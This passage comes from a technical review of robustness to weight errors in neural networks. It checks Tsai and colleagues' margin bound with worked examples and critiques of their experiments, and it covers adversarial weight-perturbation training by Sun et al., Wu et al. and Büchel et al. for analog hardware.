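where k runs from 1 to L − 1 and z* stands for hidden outputs that the errors have made as large as possible. Tsai and colleagues also prove a version in which only some layers contain errors, and each layer can have its own limit e.

The published all-layer theorem refers to a definition that uses column sums, but the proofs correctly use row sums. If a unit has two inputs with weight 1 and both inputs rise by 0.1, its weighted sum rises by 0.2. The row sum of 2 gives a bound of 0.2, but the largest column sum is 1, which would give a bound of only 0.1.

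The derivation also requires the activation function to be non-negative and monotone, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Together, these properties mean that raising a weight after the first layer never lowers its unit's output, which Tsai and colleagues use to find z*. ReLU and the sigmoid have all the required properties. GELU, a smooth function common in language models, has none of them because it dips slightly below zero, falls before it rises, and has a slope above 1 in places.

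### A worked example

For the image x = (1, 2), a first layer with rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 1) gives the sums −1 and 2.5, which ReLU turns into 0 and 2.5. If the output layer is the identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), these are also the class scores. The second class has the higher score, by a margin of 2.5.

Let e = 0.1. The image's values sum to 3, so either first-layer sum can change by up to 0.3. The output rows differ by 1 in each position, which gives D = 2. First-layer errors can reduce the margin by at most 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. The largest possible hidden outputs are 0 and 2.8, so output-layer errors can reduce it by at most 2 × 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.56. The total is 1.16, so at least 1.34 of the margin remains and the prediction cannot change.

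The true worst case is milder. The first unit's sum cannot rise above −0.7, so that unit stays off. The errors can lower the second unit's output from 2.5 to 2.2, lower its weight for the correct class to 0.9, and raise its weight for the other class to 0.1. This leaves a margin of 2.2 × 0.8 = 1.76, which is a fall of 0.74.

Of the 0.42 difference, 0.3 comes from a change that the bound includes for the first unit, which in fact stays at zero. The other 0.12 arises because the bound uses a value of 2.2 for the second unit when calculating the first-layer damage, but 2.8 when calculating the output-layer damage.

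The table compares the result with other ways of estimating the same fall.

| Method | Estimated fall in margin |
|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.74 |
| Slopes of the margin | 0.80 |
| Lower and upper limits per unit (Weng and colleagues) | 0.86 |
| Formula of Tsai and colleagues | 1.16 |
| General bound with layer width and norms | 8.8 |

The second row applies the worst-case slope formula to the margin, which comes close but gives no guarantee. The third row corrects a misprint in the formula by Weng and colleagues, which adds the last term of the lower limit instead of subtracting it. Their result is tighter than 1.16 mainly because the method checks which units can switch on. The last row is an earlier bound quoted in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024). It uses only the network's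 size, its largest norm and the largest input value, so it cannot take advantage of how a particular image activates the network.

For this image, the formula by Tsai and colleagues guarantees that the prediction will not change for errors up to about e = 0.204. In fact, the prediction stays the same for any error below 0.389.

### How extra layers loosen the bound

The table shows two possible versions of a second hidden layer, inserted between the two existing layers. Both pass the hidden outputs 0 and 2.5 through unchanged, so the intact margin is still 2.5. The new layer's weights can also have errors of up to 0.1.

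| Rows of the added layer | Bound on the fall | True worst fall |
|---|---|---|
| No added layer | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| (2, 0) and (−1, 1) | 2.43 | 1.18 |

In the last row, the larger weights multiply the output of the first unit, which stays off, so they do no harm for this image. But they raise the layer's row sum from 1 to 2 and double the bound's estimate of the damage from first-layer errors. The bound now barely guarantees the prediction, although more than half of the margin would remain under the worst errors.

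In wide layers the slack can be much larger. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. The row sum is 10, so the bound allows the error to grow tenfold in each layer. If the input errors are equally large and have independent random signs, they mostly cancel, and the output error is typically about as large as one input error. After three such layers, the bound is 1,000 times larger than the typical error. Errors chosen by a worst-case attacker can do more damage than random ones, but they still cannot usually reach the bound, because each unit has its own pattern of positive and negative weights and one set of input errors cannot match all the patterns at once.

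Tsai and colleagues call their analysis tight, and they describe a case that reaches the bound for errors in the first layer of a three-layer network. In this case, the output weights are all positive, each weight for one class is larger than the corresponding weight for the other, and the rows of the middle layer all have the same absolute sum. The middle weights must also not cancel one another, and ReLU must pass the errors on. Trained networks rarely meet these conditions.

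The bound is even looser for convolutional layers, because Tsai and colleagues write the convolution as one large matrix and sum over all of the layer's inputs. Each output of a 5 × 5 filter on a 32 × 32 colour image depends on only 75 input values, but the sum includes all 3,072.

### Where the bound can fail

With three or more layers, the formula can also give too small a value. Tsai and colleagues calculate z* by raising every weight by e, except first-layer weights with negative inputs, which they lower by e. This gives the largest possible outputs in the first hidden layer, but not necessarily in later ones, because a negative weight turns a lower input into a higher output.

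For example, suppose the input is 1 and the two first-layer units have weights of 2 and 1. The second hidden layer has one unit with weights 1 and −1, and the output weights are 1 for class A and 0 for class B. Class A leads by 1. By the formula, with e = 0.1, the lead can grow by at most 0.784. But errors can change the first-layer weights to 2.1 and 0.9 and the next two weights to 1.1 and −0.9, so that the second hidden layer outputs 1.5. With output weights of 1.1 and −0.1, the lead becomes 1.8, an increase of 0.80. The theorem is meant to hold for every pair of classes, so this would matter if class B were correct.

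The formula can be repaired by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each hidden unit, as Weng and colleagues do, and using the upper limits in place of z*. The bound in this example then becomes 0.82. The excess over the original formula is small, and slack elsewhere in the formula probably makes up for it in most networks, but a certificate has to hold in every case. The two-layer example above is unaffected.

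*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) describes a more serious failure in another kind of certificate, one for changes to a classifier's internal features instead of its weights. Under a published formula based on the flatness of the loss, changes of up to 0.0299 would raise the loss by no more than 0.0001, but a change of 0.01 raised it by 0.00232. The formula omitted the term proportional to the size of the change, which is the largest term when the change is small.

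### The loss function

The complete loss for one training image is

cross-entropy + λ · max η + μ · Σₘ (Rₘ + Cₘ).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, η is the margin bound for the correct class against one wrong class, and the maximum is over all wrong classes. In the third, Cₘ is the largest absolute column sum of layer m, and the sum is over all layers. The numbers λ and μ set the strengths of the two penalties. In the two-layer example, the second term is 1.16λ. The row and column sums are both 2 in the first layer and both 1 in the output layer, so the third term is 6μ.

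Computing all of this requires only the row and column sums and roughly one more pass through the network, with the raised weights, to find z*. The result is directly differentiable, so training needs neither a search nor the second derivatives that a gradient penalty requires.

If λ = 1 and η is a valid bound, the sum of the first two terms is an upper limit on the cross-entropy under the worst perturbation, because cross-entropy never rises by more than the largest fall in any margin. In the example, cross-entropy is 0.079 with intact weights and 0.159 in the true worst case, and the limit is 0.079 + 1.16 = 1.24.

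The guarantee does not hold for smaller values of λ. The best-performing digit classifier that Tsai and colleagues report used λ = 0.0125, which in the example gives 0.079 + 0.0145, or about 0.093, less than the worst-case cross-entropy. A penalty with such a low weight can still push training in a useful direction, but it no longer bounds how much weight errors can increase the cross-entropy.

### Why the loss includes row and column sums

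The third term comes from a theorem about accuracy on new data. Training images can be a misleading sample, especially if training chooses from a set of networks flexible enough to fit accidents in the data. *Rademacher complexity* measures this flexibility by how closely the losses of the best-matching network in the set can follow random labels of +1 or −1 assigned to the training images. A set that can follow random labels well can also fit patterns that will not recur in new images.

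Tsai and colleagues apply this idea to networks with errors in one layer, and extend it to several layers in an appendix. They use a simpler bound on the fall in margin, Ψ, which multiplies e and the summed pixel values by column sums for the layers before the damage and row sums for the layers after it. The column sums limit how large the inputs to the damaged layer can be. The row sums limit how much the resulting errors can grow. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

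worst-case test error ≤ T + (A + B)/γ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here T is the share of training images whose margin is at most Ψ + γ, where γ is a safety allowance chosen in advance. A measures the flexibility of ordinary training, and B measures the extra flexibility from including Ψ.

B is simple because the weights enter Ψ only as a factor common to all images. Changing the weights therefore cannot raise Ψ for the images with random label +1 while lowering it for the others, so most of the labels cancel. With 10,000 images of equal brightness, the signed total is typically no larger than the contribution of 100 images. B is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of images, to e, and to the product of the row and column sums. Smaller sums therefore reduce the possible gap between training and test error.

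Penalizing the sums has a similar effect on A, which contains the product of the layers' *spectral norms*. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and it is at most the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum.

The theorem contains products of norms, but the penalty adds the norms. Two layers with row sums of 1 and 100 have the same product as two layers with row sums of 10 and 10, yet the penalty is 101 for the first pair and 20 for the second. The penalty therefore also pushes the layers toward similar norms. Tsai and colleagues also tried adding the logarithms of the norms. This sum depends only on the product, so it follows the theorem more closely.

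The theorem is too weak to use as a numerical guarantee. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. The digit classifier has four layers and 784 inputs. If all the images have the same length as vectors, A/γ is more than 500 with 1,000 training images and more than 100 with 60,000, whatever the weights are. Shrinking the weights does not help, because the margins shrink too and γ has to be smaller than the margins. If no image has a margin above γ, T is already 1. Tsai et al. call the bounds for their trained networks non-vacuous, but they mean that the norms in the bounds fell as the training set grew.

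The theorem also involves a different loss from the one used in training. In the theorem, Ψ is subtracted from the margin before the loss is calculated, whereas in training, η is added after the cross-entropy is calculated. This difference affects whether the penalty favors the right networks.

### What penalizing the bound rewards

If the bound is valid and η is smaller than the margin, the weight errors it covers can't change the prediction. If η is larger, they may or may not change it. Training on η is useful only if lowering it also lowers the actual damage from these errors, relative to the margin.

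A penalty on η sometimes correctly favours the more robust network. Multiplying the first layer of the two-layer example by 10 and dividing the output layer by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, but raises the bound from 1.16 to 5.12 and the true worst fall from 0.74 to 5.03. The penalty would therefore favour the original version.

Gonon and colleagues criticize earlier bounds because such rescaling can make them arbitrarily pessimistic. Their bound compares the products of weights along each route through the network, which rescaling leaves unchanged, and requires that no weight changes sign. It suits comparisons between two given networks, such as one before and after pruning. But a penalty against fixed-size errors has to change under rescaling, because rescaling changes how much damage those errors do.

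Because the bound is loose, training to minimize it can make small adjustments that leave the network less robust. The rescaling that minimizes the bound multiplies the first layer by 1.095 and divides the output layer by the same number. This lowers the bound from 1.160 to 1.155 but raises the true worst fall in the margin from 0.74 to 0.76. The bound counts errors in the unit that stays off, so it overestimates the damage from errors in the first layer, and minimizing it makes that layer's weights too large.

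The penalty also uses the worst perturbation for each image separately, but a real network has the same damaged weights for all images. An error that lowers the score of class A relative to class B hurts images of A and helps images of B, so the two worst cases cannot occur together. Averaging η over the training set therefore overstates the damage that a single perturbation can do.

The larger problem is that scaling down the weights lowers η, even though it makes a ReLU network less tolerant of fixed-size errors. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the weights in the two-layer example by the same factor while keeping e at 0.1. The last two columns show the cross-entropy plus η and the cross-entropy calculated after subtracting η from the margin.

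| Factor | Intact margin | η | Worst-case margin | η added to the loss | η subtracted from the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.61 | 0.285 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.16 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.26 | 8.46 | 2.26 | 0.0004 |

The network with the smallest weights is the most fragile of the three, because the errors can remove more than half of its margin, compared with 15% for the network with the largest weights. Yet it has the lowest η, and adding η to the loss with λ = 1 gives it the lowest total loss of the three. Setting all the weights to zero would lower the total further, to 0.81. This helps explain why λ has to be small in practice. At λ = 0.0125, the cross-entropy outweighs the penalty and the best factor is about 1.6.

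Subtracting η from the margin gives the correct order and a tighter bound on the worst-case cross-entropy, 0.23 instead of 1.24 for the original weights. An image whose margin is already much larger than η then contributes almost nothing to the loss, whereas the version that adds η keeps pushing that image's η down. Tsai et al. subtract η in their theory but not in their training loss.

The third term has the same problem in a stronger form, because halving all the weights always halves it. On its own, it favors smaller weights, which fixed-size errors damage more easily. Combined with cross-entropy, it can still help if it makes the network reach the same margins with smaller row and column sums, or if it improves accuracy on new data.

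On analog hardware, errors grow with the weights, so e should too. The theorem allows this because each layer can have its own limit. If e is 10% of the largest weight in each layer, η in the example is 46% of the margin however the weights are scaled. Shrinking the weights still lowers η and the norm penalty without making the network more robust. Dividing η by the margin would remove this false reward.

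## What the experiments of Tsai et al. show, and the comparison with weight decay

A loose bound can still be useful in training, because it only has to move the weights toward more robust values. Tsai and colleagues trained small image classifiers on their full loss and then attacked the weights. These classifiers withstood the attacks much better than classifiers trained on cross-entropy alone. The experiments do not show whether ordinary weight decay would have done as well.

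### Handwritten digits under attack

The main tests used MNIST. The network had four dense layers with 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, ReLU activations and no biases, for a total of about 111,000 weights. Training lasted 20 passes through the data. The margin bound covered errors in every layer, and the *training radius*, the largest error it allowed in any weight, was 0.01.

Tsai and colleagues then ran a 200-step PGD attack on the weights. The *test radius* is the furthest the attack could move any weight.

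| Test radius | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, tailored loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.32% | 80.30% |
| 0.005 | 19.01% | 50.20% |
| 0.008 | 9.74% | 39.87% |
| 0.01 | 9.74% | 39.83% |
| 0.02 | 8.92% | 39.57% |

The attacked standard network almost certainly answered "8" for every image at radii of 0.008 and 0.01, and "5" for every image at 0.02. Its accuracies at these radii, the lowest it reached, match the shares of 8s and 5s in the MNIST test set, which has 974 and 892 of them among its 10,000 images. This suggests that the attack used one set of damaged weights for the whole test set, as a hardware fault would, because choosing new weights for each image could have made nearly every answer wrong. The test is therefore more realistic than the margin bound, which assumes the worst case for each image separately.

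With the tailored loss, accuracy fell by suspiciously little, only 0.3 points, when the attack radius rose from 0.008 to 0.02. The search may have stalled. It maximizes the cross-entropy, which can rise because wrong answers become more confident, even if no right answers change. It can also switch off ReLU units, and the weights leading into a unit that is off for every image have a gradient of zero. An attack with 100 steps gave similar results, so adding steps might not help. Restarting the search from several random points would be a better check. Without that check, 40% is only an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy at 0.02, which could be much lower.

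### Which part of the loss helps

The margin bound (strength λ) and the norm penalty (strength μ) each improved robustness alone, and using both improved it most. With λ = 0.0125 and μ = 0.045, the area under the curve of accuracy against test radius was about twice that of the standard network.

Tsai and colleagues searched over combinations of the two strengths, keeping λ between 0.01 and 0.015 and raising μ from zero to at most 0.05. They found that robustness suffered when both were too large or too small. They report test accuracy for this search and do not mention using separate images to choose the settings, so the best combination may look somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

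The exact form of the norm penalty seems to matter little. Replacing the row and column sums with their logarithms gave comparable and sometimes slightly better results. In another experiment, Tsai et al. dropped the norm penalty and found that the product of the layers' spectral norms still shrank as the training set grew. They attribute this to the margin bound, which also restrains the weights. If the norm penalty is partly redundant and its form can vary, plain weight decay is an obvious candidate to replace it.

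The weights of the robust network were more concentrated around a mean close to zero than those of the standard network. This supports the tailored loss, because the gain probably did not come from simply enlarging the weights.

### A small convolutional network

For CIFAR-10, Tsai and colleagues used two convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. The training radius was again 0.01, and μ was 0.0001 in all the robust networks. The table shows accuracy at four test radii, where 0 means intact weights.

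| λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.73% | 13.08% | 10.15% | 10.00% |
| 0.000324 | 51.10% | 33.90% | 23.16% | 11.58% |
| 0.00045 | 47.28% | 36.82% | 27.78% | 16.53% |
| 0.0005 | 42.71% | 38.68% | 30.20% | 11.50% |
| 0.00055 | 42.79% | 32.90% | 25.30% | 17.10% |
| 0.0006 | 38.17% | 30.21% | 24.55% | 17.55% |

At a radius of 0.001, the best robust network had 38.68% accuracy under attack and the standard one had 13.08%, but the robust network's clean accuracy was 16 points lower. The mildest penalty gave a better trade-off: it lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 points and raised accuracy under attack by 20.8 points.

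All five robust networks beat the standard one by at least 17 points at this radius, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking among the five is much less certain. The network with λ = 0.0005 was the best of them at a radius of 0.0015 and the worst at 0.0025, while the networks with the next lower and next higher λ declined more evenly. Random differences between training runs could easily produce this pattern.

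These networks tolerate only weight errors much smaller than the training radius. At a quarter of that radius, none of them reached 18% accuracy. The margin bound is especially loose for convolutional layers, and λ had to be about 25 times smaller than for the digit classifier, so the loss is far from guaranteeing robustness at a radius of 0.01.

The standard network's clean accuracy of 58.73% is also low for CIFAR-10; the small VGG-style network of Alizadeh and colleagues reached 92.49%. A more accurate network might have larger margins even without the penalty, and could gain either more or less from it than this network did. The CIFAR-10 experiment includes no comparison with weight decay.

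### Rounding and training time

Tsai and colleagues also rounded the weights of trained digit classifiers to 2 bits, which leaves four possible values. The standard network lost 85.14 points of accuracy and the robust one lost 28.71.

This large difference is more likely to come from the more concentrated weight distribution than directly from the margin bound, because rounding may move weights much further than the training radius. If the four values are evenly spaced from −0.3 to 0.3, for example, rounding can move a weight by 0.1, which is ten times that radius. With fewer outlying weights, the four values can lie closer together, which makes the rounding errors smaller. Weight clipping and weight decay can also reduce outlying weights, but the rounding test did not include them. The result also depends on how the rounding range is set, which the description of the test does not specify.

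The loss increases training time by only about 31%, from 5.125 to 6.69 seconds for one pass through the training data. The gradient penalty of Alizadeh and colleagues made training more than eight times slower, although that was measured on larger networks.

### The comparison with weight decay

To test whether their norm penalty was necessary, Tsai and colleagues replaced it with an L1 penalty (the sum of the weights' absolute values) or an L2 penalty (ordinary weight decay). They kept the margin bound in the loss, trained on only 1,000 images, and tried values of μ from 0 to 0.008.

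The L2 networks in this experiment were therefore already trained with the main tailored penalty. The paper doesn't compare the full loss with cross-entropy plus weight decay, which is the comparison a practitioner would want. At most, the experiment can show which norm penalty works best alongside the margin bound.

Tsai and colleagues concluded that only their loss narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and improved robustness. This claim is surprising because they noted earlier in the paper that their theory also supports an L1 penalty. The table gives accuracy under attack without the added penalty (μ = 0) and at the best value of μ.

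| Training radius | Test radius | Tailored, μ = 0 | L2, μ = 0 | L1, μ = 0 | Tailored, best μ | L2, best μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 67.93% | 68.13% | 68.57% | 75.10% | 74.72% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 55.11% | 52.85% | 43.50% | 61.28% | 58.09% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 67.95% | 65.78% | 38.34% | 68.59% | 68.00% |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 55.49% | 47.58% | 27.83% | 55.49% | 51.05% |

The results do not fit the claim that only the tailored loss helps. With a training radius of 0.01, L2 improved accuracy by more than five percentage points over no norm penalty at both test radii. It came within 0.38 points of the tailored penalty at the smaller test radius and was 3.19 points behind at the larger one. L2 also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. At the smaller test radius, the gap fell from 5.87 points to 0.85 when μ was 0.004, then widened again at higher values.

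The μ = 0 columns raise a more basic problem. When μ is zero the added penalty disappears, so all three columns describe networks trained on the same loss. Their accuracies should differ only by chance, yet in the third row they range from 38.34% to 67.95%. Either the results vary so much from run to run that the differences between penalties are too small to interpret, or the three experiments differed in some way that the paper does not mention, so the penalties were not compared under the same conditions.

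Much of the tailored penalty's apparent lead over L2 was already present at μ = 0, where neither penalty has any effect. That was true of 2.26 of the 3.19 points in the second row. In the last two rows, L2 improved more over its own result at μ = 0 than the tailored penalty did. In the last row, every positive value of μ made the tailored network less accurate, so its best result is the one without the norm penalty.

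Tsai and colleagues report no error bars and did not repeat their experiments with other random seeds. Their results vary erratically with μ. For the tailored penalty in the second row, accuracy was 61.28% at μ = 0.004, 54.40% at 0.006 and 58.86% at 0.008. Picking the best of five such numbers favours whichever penalty had a lucky run.

Repeated runs matter more for perturbed accuracy than for clean accuracy. Jacobson and colleagues trained three copies of each network with different random seeds and tested them with ten draws of weight noise. For a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.04 points across the copies. Under the strongest noise, the standard deviation was 3.64 points. The networks and errors differed from those in the digit experiment, but a single run is a weak basis for ranking two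 penalties that are three points apart.

### Why the L1 penalty collapsed

Training with L1 produced a usable network only when the training radius was 0.01 and μ was at most 0.002. With μ at 0.002, the network's accuracy at the smaller test radius was 53.58%, compared with 68.57% without L1. Training accuracy ended below 10% at every higher μ, and at every positive μ when the training radius was 0.05.

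This is better evidence about the choice of μ than about L1 penalties, because the same μ has a very different effect in each penalty. At each step, an L1 penalty pulls every weight toward zero, while the tailored penalty pulls only on the row and the column with the largest sums in each layer. Those rows and columns contain about 1,240 of the network's 111,000 weights, so the L1 penalty acts on about 90 times as many.

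The strength of that pull can be roughly calculated. With 1,000 images in batches of 32, 20 passes make 640 steps. The learning rate was 0.01, so an L1 penalty with μ = 0.002 can move a weight by 640 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.0128. The training also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. A typical setting of 0.9 multiplies a steady pull by ten, to 0.128. Common software starts the first-layer weights of such a network within about 0.04 or 0.08 of zero, so the penalty can reduce most of them to zero unless the cross-entropy counteracts it. A network whose weights are all zero gives every class the same score and does no better than guessing, which matches the reported failures.

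The range of μ may also have put L2 at a disadvantage. With a training radius of 0.01, L2 did best at μ = 0.002, the smallest positive value in the experiment, so a weaker penalty might have done better. The tailored penalty did best in the middle of the range. L2's accuracy at the smaller test radius fell to 63.72% at μ = 0.008, but some decline is expected because errors of a fixed size do more harm when the weights are smaller.

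A fair comparison would tune each penalty over its own range and repeat every setting with several random seeds. It would also include networks trained with weight decay and no margin bound. Testing with errors proportional to the weights would remove the disadvantage weight decay has when errors have a fixed size.

### The failed attempt to train on attacked weights

Tsai and colleagues also tried the more direct method of running the weight PGD attack during training. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.01, the resulting networks scored between 10% and 14% at every test radius. They concluded that training with the attack in this way does not produce robust networks.

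Accuracy did not depend on the size of the attack. It was 10% at a radius of 0.001 and 14% at 0.008, whereas a network that had learned to read digits should do better when the errors are smaller. Training must therefore have failed, so these results do not test robustness. All the figures are multiples of 2%, as they would be if the test used only 50 images, so the small differences between them mean little.

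The failure is unsurprising at this radius, because the same attack made a fully trained standard network give one answer to every image. A network trained from random weights using only gradients computed at such damaged weights has little to learn from. Stutz and colleagues avoided a similar failure by delaying their bit errors until the loss had fallen. Jacobson and colleagues found that gradually increasing the perturbation size during training helped both SAM and random weight perturbation. The digit experiment did not test a gradual start, a smaller radius, or mixing in gradients from the intact weights.

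The baseline therefore shows that one simple method of training on attacked weights fails, and He's poor results from training on flipped bits confirm that the approach is hard to get right. The baseline does not show that a margin bound works better than a well-designed attack during training. Other researchers obtained useful penalties from attacked weights at about the same time.

### Later use of the loss

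As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a test of this loss. Later researchers have cited the paper mainly for its theory. *Minimum sharpness* (2021), for example, lists it among theoretical works that connect the sharpness of the loss surface with weight perturbations and robustness. In 2026, Jacobson and colleagues compared two ways of training for noisy weights, SAM and random weight perturbation, but did not include this loss.

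The availability of the code may have played a part. Tsai and colleagues say in the main text that the code is in the supplementary material, but in the paper's checklist they say they will share it on request.

The most detailed later assessment, Evans and Tanner's *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), concerns the bound. Evans and Tanner derive an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen change in the network's output. For a single image, the size of this change is the required shift in the layer's sums divided by the length of the layer's input vector. They call the bounds of Tsai et al. "far less precise", because those bounds assume the worst case at each layer. This matches the slack in the worked examples above, where the bound grew with weights that did no harm.

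Replacing the margin bound with the exact formula in training would not be simple. The formula covers errors in one layer at a time and measures their combined size, whereas the margin bound limits the error in each weight separately and can cover all the layers at once. The formula also requires the later layers to be invertible near their current values, which ReLU often prevents. For errors in several layers, Evans and Tanner use a more general bound based on the margin and on how fast the output can change with the weights, which they acknowledge is less precise than their exact formula.

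## 2021 and 2022: penalizing the change in output when weights are attacked

A margin bound can overestimate the worst damage that weight errors could cause. The alternative is to search for a harmful weight change at every training step and train the network to reduce its measured effect. Tsai and colleagues tried a simple version and got networks that had learned almost nothing, but two other groups succeeded. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained on the loss at attacked weights. Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021), in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*, penalized the change in the network's output and also tested whether this helps against random errors.

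### One gradient step as an estimate of the worst case

Sun and colleagues measure a network's vulnerability by the largest rise in loss that a weight perturbation of limited size can cause. They estimate this rise from the slopes alone. If no weight may move by more than e, the estimate is e · Σᵢ |gᵢ|, the same formula Alizadeh and colleagues use. If the length of the whole perturbation is limited to e instead, the most harmful direction is that of the gradient, and the loss rises by about e times the gradient's length.

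A random perturbation of the same length does far less harm because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With k weights, its slope term is typically about 1/√k of the worst case. Sun and colleagues tested a language model with about 24 million weights, which makes this ratio about 1/4,900. They drew 10,000 random perturbations, and in 99.5% of the draws the loss changed by less than 0.00007, while the slope formula gives 0.044 for the worst direction.

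The same gap appears in the accuracy of a ResNet-34. In the table, every weight moves by an equal amount, either randomly up or down, or in the direction that raises the loss. "Same" means that accuracy is within 0.1 points of the intact network's.

| Change to each weight | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, attack | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
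| 0.0001 | same | 62.2% | same | 93.3% |
| 0.001 | same | 22.2% | same | 36.1% |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 75.1% | 10.0% |

Sun and colleagues also attacked a few parameters at a time to find which parts of a network are most sensitive. These were the normalization layers in both the ResNet and a translation network, which agrees with what Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found for flipped bits.

For training, they minimize

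(1 − α) · loss(w) + α · loss(w + d),

where d is the attack computed from the current batch of examples. For small attacks this is the ordinary loss plus αe times the size of the gradient. With a limit on each weight, it becomes the L1 gradient penalty of Alizadeh and colleagues.

The attack approximates the effect of that penalty with less computation. In the two-weight network with u = 2, v = 1 and a desired output of 3, the slopes of the loss are −1 and −2, and the slopes of the L1 penalty are −2 and −5. An attack with e = 0.01 moves the weights to 1.99 and 0.99, where the slopes of the loss are −1.0196 and −2.0495. Dividing the changes in the loss slopes by 0.01 gives −1.96 and −4.95, close to the slopes of the penalty. Training can therefore treat the attack as fixed and compute one extra gradient, without the second derivatives that made the explicit penalty slow. Training then applies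 the update to the intact weights, so it does more than undo the attack.

The table compares ordinary training with this method. The attack size is the length of the perturbation across all the weights. Higher numbers are better except for perplexity, which measures how poorly the language model predicts the next word.

| Task | Intact, ordinary | Intact, new loss | Attack size | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, new loss |
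|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (accuracy) | 66.56 | 67.06 | 0.2 | 41.79 | 52.51 |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 94.26 | 96.12 | 0.2 | 71.44 | 87.92 |
| Parsing (share of links correct) | 87.26 | 87.89 | 0.05 | 72.32 | 82.06 |
| Translation (BLEU score) | 35.33 | 35.69 | 1 | 11.17 | 31.25 |
| Language model (perplexity) | 70.09 | 68.28 | 18 | 452.03 | 70.61 |

The ordinary image classifiers already used weight decay and the translation network used dropout, so the gains were in addition to any from these generic regularizers. Clean performance improved on every task.

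The evidence for robustness is narrower than the table suggests, because Sun and colleagues tested the trained networks only with their own one-step attack, not with random errors. The attacks also had a fixed size, so training could make a network resist them by enlarging its weights. Büchel and colleagues later saw the weights of small dense networks grow when they trained against fixed-size attacks, but not when they used relative attacks.

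The language model is the most suspicious case. Its training attack moved every weight by 0.1, making the whole perturbation about 27 times as long as the largest one in the test. Its weight decay was about 400 times weaker than the image classifiers'. Larger weights are a likely reason its perplexity hardly changed under attack, but Sun and colleagues do not report their size.

In *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (2021), Zhang, Luo and other members of the same group split the earlier attack into several small steps and minimized the average loss over them. They found that defending the whole network did not strengthen every part of it, so they added a version that attacks only chosen parameters.

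### Attacking the weights to protect against altered images

A closely related method has a different purpose. Attackers can fool an image classifier by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial training* counters this by training on such altered images, but the protection carries over poorly to images the network hasn't seen. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, one network trained this way classified 84% of altered training images correctly but only 43% of altered test images.

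*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) introduces AWP, a method meant to narrow this gap. AWP finds altered images, then moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images. The change to each layer is limited to a fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, typically 0.5%. Training computes the gradient at the moved weights and applies it to the original ones. This adds only about 8% to the computation, because finding the altered images already takes ten gradient steps.

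AWP raised accuracy under a strong set of image attacks from 52.60% to 54.04% with standard adversarial training, and from 53.08% to 56.17% with a variant called TRADES. In a smaller network, the best accuracy on altered images rose from 52.79% to 55.39%, while L1 and L2 weight penalties gave no improvement over stopping training early. All these accuracies are for networks with intact weights, so AWP counts as a generic regularizer in the comparison of penalties for weight errors, although it attacks the weights.

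### The output-change penalty

Büchel and colleagues designed their method for analog chips. Manufacturing differences give every chip its own fixed set of weight errors, called *device mismatch*. Calibrating or retraining each chip separately would be expensive, so they wanted one network that works on all of them. On such a chip, they measured roughly Gaussian errors with a standard deviation proportional to the intended value. They therefore model the standard deviation of the error in a weight w as ζ|w|, where ζ is the mismatch level. At ζ = 0.3, a weight of 2 has a typical error of 0.6.

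Each training step works as follows:

1. Copy the weights and shift each copy by a small random amount proportional to its size.
2. Run the batch through both sets of weights. Measure how far the outputs differ, and compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the copied weights.
3. Move every copied weight by ζ|w|/N in the direction that increases the difference. Pull back any copy that is now more than ζ|w| from its original.
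4. After N rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the original weights to reduce the total loss.

The ζ in step 3 is the size of the training attack, which need not equal the mismatch of the finished chip. The total loss is

cross-entropy + β · KL(intact output, attacked output).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, Q) is the sum over the classes of P · ln(P/Q), where P and Q are the predicted probabilities. When the two outputs are identical, the divergence and its gradient are both zero. Step 1 therefore includes a random shift, because without it the attack would have no direction to follow.

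The penalty does not use the correct labels, so it increases with any change in the output, even an improvement. If the correct class has a score of uv = 2 and the only other class scores zero, the network gives the correct class a probability of 88.1%. Lowering both weights by 10% reduces this to 83.5%, and raising them by 10% increases it to 91.8%. The divergence is 0.0083 in both cases, although the cross-entropy rises when the weights are lowered and falls when they are raised.

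Büchel and colleagues prefer this separation because cross-entropy trains for the task and the penalty trains for stability, with β setting the balance. Raising β made the loss flatter around the trained weights and increased the training loss, as expected, but did not consistently raise the test loss. They recommend the largest β that still performs well on validation data.

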